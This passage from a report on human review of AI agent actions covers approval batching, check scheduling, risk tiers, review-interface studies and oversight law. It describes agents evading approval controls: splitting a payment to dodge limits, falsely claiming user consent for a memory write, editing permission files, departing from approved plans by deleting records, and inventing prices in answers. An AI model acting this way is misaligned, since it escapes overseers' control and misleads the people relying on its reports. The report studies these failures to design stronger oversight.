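Sixty separate requests give the reviewer the most control in theory, but the last 20 will probably get little attention. A batch works well if its items are alike in every way that matters to the decision. Software could put the 57 pairs with the same name, address and tax number in one request and list the other three separately, with the differences marked. A single yes or no for all 60 would force the reviewer to accept three doubtful merges or reject 57 good ones. A grouped request can also allow separate answers, as in *The Decision Packet*, which takes one for each question on its page.

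An agent can also divide one large action into many small ones that don't need approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack that split a payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when the software had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. Software that lets small actions run without approval therefore has to keep a running total.

Approving a plan replaces many prompts with one, and it lets the reviewer object to the whole approach before the agent starts. But the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find. For example, a reviewer might approve a plan to merge customer records. If a merge then fails because two records use different currencies, the agent might delete one record and recreate it, losing the customer's order history, even though the reviewer never considered deletion.

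Such departures are common. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, on average about a third of the planned steps were either missing from the log or out of order. Automated reviewers can also treat an earlier approval as covering more than it does. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but mistaken something earlier in the session for consent. For example, a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

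A plan should therefore list the effects that the approval covers, such as "up to 60 merges, original records kept, no messages sent". The software can then ask again before any call that would have an effect not on the list. Many developers want something similar. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, some of whom had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested. Of these, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

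Reviewing finished work interrupts people least. YoloFS stages an agent's changes for review at the end. On 112 routine tasks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, agents using it succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts (99%) and interrupted the user less. But the result of a long task can be too big to review well. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write.

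### How often to check reversible work

For work that the agent can redo, a simple calculation shows how many steps to allow between checks. Let *k* be the time one check takes, *q* the chance that a step goes wrong and *r* the time needed to redo a step. If the reviewer checks every *n* steps, checking costs *k*/*n* per step. A mistake will on average occur about halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about *n*/2 steps. Since a mistake occurs in a fraction *q* of steps, redoing work costs *qrn*/2 per step. The total is

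cost per step = *k*/*n* + *qrn*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*n* = √(2*k*/(*qr*))

If a check takes 30 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes 60 seconds, then *n* = √50, or about 7 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing work, per step | Total, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
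| 1 | 30.0 s | 0.6 s | 30.6 s |
| 3 | 10.0 s | 1.8 s | 11.8 s |
| 7 | 4.3 s | 4.2 s | 8.5 s |
| 15 | 2.0 s | 9.0 s | 11.0 s |
| 30 | 1.0 s | 18.0 s | 19.0 s |

A rough estimate of the error rate is good enough, since any interval from 5 to 10 steps gives a total within about 6% of the minimum. Because of the square root, an agent has to become four times as reliable before the best interval doubles.

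The formula assumes that mistakes are rare and independent, that the reviewer catches every one at the next check, and that the agent can restart from the step that went wrong. If the software can only go back to the previous check, the agent has to redo every step since then, and the best interval between checks falls to 5 steps.

Missed mistakes have a larger effect. If the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes at each check, a mistake goes uncaught for one extra interval on average, and the best interval falls to about 4 steps. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the best interval falls to about 2 steps. But checking every second step would tire the reviewer further and lower the catch rate again, which the formula leaves out because it treats the catch rate as fixed. Past a certain point, making each check easier is better than adding more checks.

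Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate a schedule of checks more exactly. They watched eight people supervise agents, and most followed the same routine of looking at the result, going back through the steps to find the first mistake, telling the agent how to fix it and waiting while it redid the rest. Their model assigns a time to each part of this routine and allows a different error rate for each step of the task. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find which checks minimize the expected total time.

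This lets the schedule put checks where mistakes are likely. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the checks were closest together around the four steps that were unusually unreliable. When every step is equally reliable, the simple formula gives similar answers. In another simulation, a check took 10 seconds, redoing a step took 10 seconds, and looking for the mistake took 3 seconds for each step the user inspected. When steps succeeded 99% of the time, the formula gives a check every 12 steps, and the model by Zhou and colleagues scheduled only the final check. At 70%, the formula gives a check about every 2 steps, and the model scheduled one after nearly every step.

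They also tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. It saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but it added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the schedule.

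This is good evidence that intermediate checks save time when agents make frequent mistakes. But six of the seven trials each person completed contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that a check reveals any mistake, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the earlier eight-person study, participants missed a mistake.

### Why irreversible actions need their own check

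The interval formula measures a mistake by the time needed to redo the work. If an agent emails the wrong discount code to every customer at step 3, a check at step 7 comes too late because the agent can't unsend the email. A shorter interval helps only if a check happens to come just before step 3. The software has to identify the irreversible step and ask the user before running it, however recently the user last checked. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

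Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be and how likely the reviewer is to catch it. If these are *p*, *L* and *d*, the check saves more than it costs when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 40 hours of work. The expected loss is 144 seconds, so a 30-second check is worthwhile if the reviewer always catches the problem. A reviewer who catches it 13.6% of the time prevents an expected loss of only about 20 seconds, so the check takes more time than it saves. The reviewer would need to catch at least 21% of harmful actions to justify it. The check also adds to the fatigue that made the reviewer miss problems.

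### Sorting actions into tiers

Asking only about actions that are hard to undo or have large effects keeps the number of requests down. Reversibility and impact are separate questions, because an action can be easy to undo and still take a shop offline for an afternoon, while a short email to a colleague is permanent but usually harmless. For the agent that merges customer records, the tiers could look like this:

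| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Merge two records and keep the originals: run it and log it | Switch the website to the merged list: ask first |
| **Hard to undo** | Email one customer: run it, up to a daily limit | Email every customer or delete the originals: ask each time, in a separate request |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing in which the agent can, by default, read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder and before submitting a workflow to run. Even small edits outside those folders need approval because some of the files there control the agent's permissions, and an agent that could change them without asking could remove the approval requirement itself.

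Claude Code's auto mode also uses tiers. According to Anthropic, tools that only read or search run without review, and so do edits inside the project, which users can examine later through version control. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues had found no production system that varied its prompts by estimated risk. They noted that varying prompts this way was the only method claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions.

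Kodathala and colleagues simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve after each prompt, and concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones matter. The ranking of the policies they compared depended on how quickly they assumed reviewers would tire.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no benefit from fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model passed on. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

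| | Every action | Model review | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they approved far more of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. The people asked about every action still approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, which shows that they weren't just refusing more actions of every kind.

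The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, because even 18 prompts are far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Yan also recruited some people directly into the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, either. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have been glad it did. Still, a designer who cuts the number of prompts can't assume that people will read the rest more carefully.

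### Actions in the wrong tier

Sorting actions by risk introduces a new kind of error, because the software can put an action in the wrong tier. The user gets an unnecessary prompt if a harmless action is placed in a high tier, and nobody sees a dangerous action placed in a low tier until it has run.

Many products sort shell commands by their text, which is unreliable. A rule that stops `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python program that deletes the same files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, filters that checked a command's text instead of its effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

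Sorting tools by meaning works better but still produces mistakes. Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences, using each tool's name, description and input format. If a user had banned one kind of action, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools of that kind and blocked 4% of the other tools. Asking the user whenever the model's confidence was low changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Most of the dangerous mistakes remained because the model had made them with high confidence. The test set was designed to be difficult, so the rates for ordinary tools may be lower. But none of the tools had a deliberately misleading description, which an attacker could easily write.

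Reading can also be in the wrong tier. An agent that reads a password can disclose it, which nobody can undo, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the harm in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Still, reading changes nothing, and 98.1% of the respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to permit read-only access than other kinds. A low tier for reading is reasonable in a project folder without secrets, but much riskier for an agent that can read a password file and also send messages.

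The right tier often depends on facts that the command doesn't contain. `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which can erase a day's work but does no harm if nothing has changed since the last save. Anthropic now gives its classifier the project's current status before such commands. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, since the same upload can be routine or a leak.

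The agent's explanation is a bad basis for choosing a tier. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the agent claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its long-term memory. The policy allowed such requests without approval, so the attack succeeded under every design they tried. The software should look for the request in the user's messages, and ask for approval if it isn't there.

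## How layout and evidence change what the reviewer understands

An attentive reviewer can still miss a fact that is on the screen. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the log and the ledger contained the same facts in different arrangements, but the results were too uncertain to show whether the arrangement mattered. Other researchers have tested layouts on people looking for errors in an agent's finished work.

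### Small errors in long lists of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing prototype. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

Researchers first watched people use an existing display, which lists the agent's plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions beside screenshots of the browser. One task asked how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

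The most common mistake was an estimated ticket price for the child, which the agent used in six attempts because it couldn't find the actual price. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

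The calculation gives a believable total whether the child's price is real or invented, so the total gives no reason to check further. Participants did better when they could see the result. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in only one of nine attempts, when the participant believed a log that recorded three added items, although the cart showed that the agent had added only two.

The ten wrong answers depended on the agent's ability as well as the participants' attention, since participants who noticed a mistake still had to get the agent to correct it. But the display clearly made review harder. Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

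### Flowchart, citations or specification

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation summary was a short text about the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests.

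Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could open the full record with any of the summaries.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

The ranking is only suggestive, because each format was tested on a different set of three tasks and the specification's tasks may have been easier. Each figure for wrong answers is also based on about two dozen judgements.

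Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the aquarium task could show the agent finding ticket and pass prices and comparing them. That is the right method even if the agent invented one of the prices, so a reviewer who checks only the method will approve the answer.

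Leaving the process out of the specification caused other problems. Participants took over two minutes longer per task with the specification than with the other summaries, and some couldn't relate its separate items to what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. But they liked the specification's list of assumptions, and one ranked it first among the summaries because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

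### Faster review and misplaced confidence

The final design combined the specification with the full record. Selecting a requirement scrolled to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

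The table gives each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary display | Combined design | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
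| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the combined design. The published averages imply that the combined design didn't help participants catch more errors, because they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the combined design.

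The other two results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Still, higher confidence when people miss errors is worrying for approval requests, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to open the log or ask a colleague.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks, though they didn't test a version without them. The marks were prominent and reflected the agent's own claims, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got one. A participant could easily take "the agent reports that it did this" for "somebody confirmed this". An approval request can reduce this confusion by labelling each fact as recorded in the log, claimed by the agent or unchecked.

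Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in their own browser, which may have hidden a difference between the two designs. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in daily use.

### Checks that couldn't expose the defect

Reviewers can also do extra checks and learn nothing from them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect that those tests didn't detect in the other two. Participants knew that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

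In one task, the code was supposed to total each gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge didn't necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

The study produced 71 usable cases with a silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
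|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 28 cases, participants did more than they had to and still produced no evidence of the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

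After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. About 91% of participants made extra checks in both rounds, but in the second round they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

The overall success rate of 39% is a poor guide to other defects, because rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks. Participants' alertness may also fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from six people.

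"All tests passed" in an approval request can lead reviewers to make the same mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what passing tests establish and point out requirements that no test covers. For the billing code, the request could read "All supplied tests passed. None includes a refund." This wording would direct the reviewer to a check that could expose the defect, though the study didn't test such wording.

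### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice between trusting the system, which takes no effort but risks a mistake, and checking its answer, which takes effort but reduces that risk. An explanation therefore helps if it makes checking so easy that the reviewer is better off checking than trusting. If following the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people may as well ignore it.

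In one study, 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Written directions for the same route ("left, left, up") worked less well because people had to trace them onto the maze, and they did no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

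The maze made explanations look more useful than they often are, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. An agent's explanation can read well and show no sign of the mistake. In the auditor's case, "the auditor needs the rows to verify the totals" is easy to read but hard to check. Putting "summary totals only" next to "the attachment contains raw invoice rows" lets the reviewer see the conflict directly, much as the blue line did in the maze.

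Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar difference with current language models. Participants judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants checked the answers against the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs or a model's explanation. They worked faster with the paragraphs or the explanation than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the article, but those with the explanation accepted more wrong answers.

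The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. An agent that gives reasons for its own action is in a similar position. The experiment qualifies the theory of costs, because saving reading time doesn't help if the reviewer still can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Questioning the model may not help much either. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people working with a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but eventually adopted its answer. A button that asks the agent to explain is therefore a poor substitute for a link to the log in an approval request.

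### Evidence for individual interface choices

The order of facts probably matters, but the evidence is indirect. In the study with planted misinformation, people who relied less on the model tended to read the task carefully at the start. That may be a reason to put the user's instruction at the top of a request, though careful people might read the task first wherever it appears. Some participants in Microsoft's study found the citation summary hard to check, and one said it was especially hard when the summary reversed the order of the agent's steps. A sensible layout would start with the instruction and the consequence, then give the supporting steps in the order they happened.

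A before-and-after comparison should make checking easier, because the reviewer doesn't have to remember or reconstruct the old version. When Magentic-UI revised its plan, three participants wanted to see more clearly what had changed, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test a before-and-after comparison. A list of changed prices, for example, would also leave out any price that the agent should have changed but didn't.

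Links to evidence have better support. The paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues gave reviewers the original text so they didn't have to search for it, and participants in Microsoft's final study liked being able to jump from a claim to the relevant screenshot or website. But people may trust an answer more because it comes with evidence, even if they haven't examined that evidence. Some of Microsoft's participants did this, and others didn't open every screenshot behind a claim. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking charts. A link should therefore open the exact log entry or passage that supports the claim, so that reviewers can check it quickly.

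The Verifiable Action Card makes "Deny" the default button. The case for this is based on reasoning, since the card's developers didn't test it on people. The default adds very little work for an attentive reviewer, but someone who approves dozens of requests a day could learn the extra keystroke and make it just as automatically.

Researchers have studied forced delays and questions more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In three designs meant to make people think, participants either waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, made their own choice before seeing it, or had to click to see it.

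People followed the AI's wrong ingredient choices 48% of the time with these designs and 64% of the time with ordinary explanations. But the designs did not improve people's results across all the questions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI help did best, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs and 8% for people given ordinary explanations. People tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from the AI's mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly summarises later research as showing that such measures reduce overreliance without making people better at judging when to rely on an AI system.

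A countdown on the "Approve" button would start after the agent has made its proposal, so it wouldn't reproduce the 30-second wait. That wait let participants study the meal and form an opinion before they saw the suggestion. A closer equivalent would be to ask the reviewer "What should the auditor receive?" before showing what the agent proposes to send. At 50 requests a day, a 30-second delay would add 25 minutes, so it makes sense only for rare and serious actions.

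An edit option would let a reviewer correct a wrong recipient without refusing the whole action. In the first study of Magentic-UI, four of the 12 participants wanted to answer permission requests by proposing an alternative, not only by accepting or rejecting. In the final study, three participants wanted to change the listed requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. The researchers didn't build either option. Any edit would need a new approval request, so that the approval stays bound to the exact action.

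### A deciding fact in a closed panel

Participants in Microsoft's study wanted a short overview with details they could open. This works only if the overview gives them a reason to open the details. One participant said they opened the record when they saw signs of inaccuracy. If the overview of the aquarium task gives only the family's savings, it contains no such sign, and the invented ticket price stays hidden.

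Theory predicts this because opening a panel takes effort, and approval fatigue makes people less likely to bother. In the auditor's case, a request could read "Send report.csv to the auditor?" above a closed panel called "File history". The panel would contain the deciding fact, but a reviewer who left it closed would learn no more than they would from a one-line prompt.

The visible part should therefore include the deciding fact, or at least a specific sign of it. "File history: contains raw invoice rows" is a much better label than "File history". The visible part should also include estimates and missing information, for example "One of the four ticket prices is an estimate". The agent's recommendation is better suited to a closed panel, since one of the designs by Buçinca and colleagues hid the AI's suggestion until people asked for it.

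Software can still put a deciding fact in the wrong place if it doesn't flag the fact as important. Designers could look for such mistakes by showing one group requests with the panels closed and another group the same requests with the panels open. If the second group refuses more harmful actions, something in the panels belongs on the first screen.

Even details that rarely affect a decision need to remain available. Salerno and colleagues found that users also care about being able to work out afterwards what happened.

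### Which tasks need a fuller display

The case for a short display is that people give up on long ones. Participants in Microsoft's study found the full record tiring to review, and those in the study by Irons and colleagues were almost as accurate with three paragraphs as with an article. A short display suits actions that reviewers can judge from one or two recorded facts, such as a payment to a known supplier or the deletion of a few named files. They can compare these facts with the instruction in seconds.

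The case for a fuller display is that an accurate excerpt can still leave out what matters. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given extracts worked faster but missed more key information. Their own study tentatively suggests that overreliance is worse when answers are complex, and that the whole document may then be the better source. In Microsoft's study, participants on average ranked the full record last for overall preference, but those who also ranked the formats for checking an answer put it first for that purpose.

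Completeness is especially hard to check from a short display. One task in Microsoft's first study was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and five of the ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetizer section. With a link for each recipe in the summary, a reviewer could confirm that every recipe on the list was real, but not that the list was complete. The reviewer would also need to know which pages the agent searched and how far it got.

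Work that depends on several steps or on the agent's own assumptions also needs a fuller display, but a complete chronological log is rarely the best one. Microsoft's results are weak, but they favour organising the display by requirements and assumptions, with the relevant steps attached to each.

More detail helps only a reviewer who can interpret it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When a beginner is asked to approve a change to billing code, the most useful part of the display may be a button that sends the request to someone who knows the code.

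## Legal standards and tests for meaningful review

A company that sends a hard request to a better-qualified reviewer still has to decide what counts as a meaningful review. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with people who check automated decisions. Their rules describe the qualities a reviewer should have, but not how good the review has to be.

### What EU law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Its rule on human oversight is Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in *Article 14* as amended up to 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

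- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

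These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

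Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm", so regulators have had to define what counts as human involvement. Under European guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

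### The UK's test

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Organisations can make many such decisions, but the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), lists safeguards they must provide: information about the decision and the chance to make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

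The ICO's test for meaningful involvement is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each.

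The test for meaningful involvement applies to each decision, so reviewing some candidates carefully doesn't make up for approving others without proper review. The ICO found that most employers thought they had meaningful involvement, but its evidence indicated that their tools were making solely automated decisions in practice. The ICO's guidance isn't final. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the final version is expected later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

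Most approval requests from agents fall outside all of these rules because they don't involve a significant decision about a person. Examples include requests to delete a build folder or send a report to an auditor. The rules can apply when an agent asks a manager to approve 40 rejection letters to job applicants.

### What the rules leave unmeasured

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act | ICO's test | What neither measures |
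|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence to alter the decision | Whether the reviewer catches errors |
| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | Authority and discretion | Whether reviewers ever use it |
| Understanding | Knowledge of the system's limits and output | Meaningful consideration of the decision | Whether the reviewer understood this case |
| Time | Only "necessary support" | No minimum, though the ICO warns about high volumes | Minutes per case or cases per day |

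Even if a deployer trains its staff, gives them a stop button and warns them about automation bias, they might still miss most errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Awareness of automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In an approval process, the deployer controls much of that context, including how many requests each person gets.

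The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, which could supply some of the missing detail. A minimum review time per case would be easy to check, but reviewers can wait without reading. Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of errors would be closer to the law's purpose.

### Denials signed in batches

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed denials in bulk. A program called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 took about ten seconds. Over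 two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so the doctors can't have been judging individual patients' needs. Some or even most of the denials could still have been correct, because a program can match codes accurately without a doctor.

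Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software that sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that nobody was refused care because the review took place after treatment. That is a fair point about the harm from a wrong denial, although the patient could still be left with the bill. It doesn't answer the complaint about the doctors. A patient who receives a denial signed by a doctor will reasonably assume that the doctor considered their case. If the decision was a matter of matching codes, Cigna could have told patients which code had failed to match.

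Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. One issue was whether Cigna had let the program decide medical necessity, which the patients' plans left to a medical director. A court at that stage assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors had worked.

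The ICO's test doesn't apply to an American insurer, but the doctors' reviews would clearly fail it. The doctors had the competence and presumably the authority to change a denial, but they applied the program's answer without considering it.

### Whether a signature protects anyone

Critics of this kind of review argue that the signature shifts blame from the company to the reviewer without giving the patient an extra check. The company still chooses the software, the caseload and what appears on the screen. The patient may even be worse off than under open automation, because a decision that appears to have had a human review is harder to challenge. Ben Green makes a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), warning that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

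A named signer still makes a difference. A doctor has a licence to lose and can refuse to sign. A lawyer can also question the doctor under oath about what they read, which isn't possible when a denial is fully automatic. Records of who signed what, and how quickly, can reveal that nobody was reviewing the cases.

Both arguments can be right about the same signature. Signing makes the reviewer responsible, but a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case can act on that responsibility only by refusing to do the job. A signature protects the patient only if the reviewer can see the deciding facts and can refuse to sign without being punished for working slowly. The company controls both conditions, so it should share the liability. Article 26 is a step in this direction because it requires the deployer to assign reviewers who are competent and have real authority.

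A passkey signature can't prove that the reviewer had a fair chance to notice anything wrong with the agent's action. The record of each approval should therefore include what the reviewer saw and how many other requests they answered that day.

Green also proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on individual reviewers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* explains that an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and a democratic process would have to approve it. A company could do something similar by testing its approval process before relying on it.

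### Planted violations and paired rates

The most direct test is to plant violations among ordinary requests. In the auditor's case, a tester could prepare two requests with the same file name and recipient, one with raw invoice rows attached and the other with totals. The reviewer should refuse the first and approve the second, and the software must block the planted email even if the reviewer approves it.

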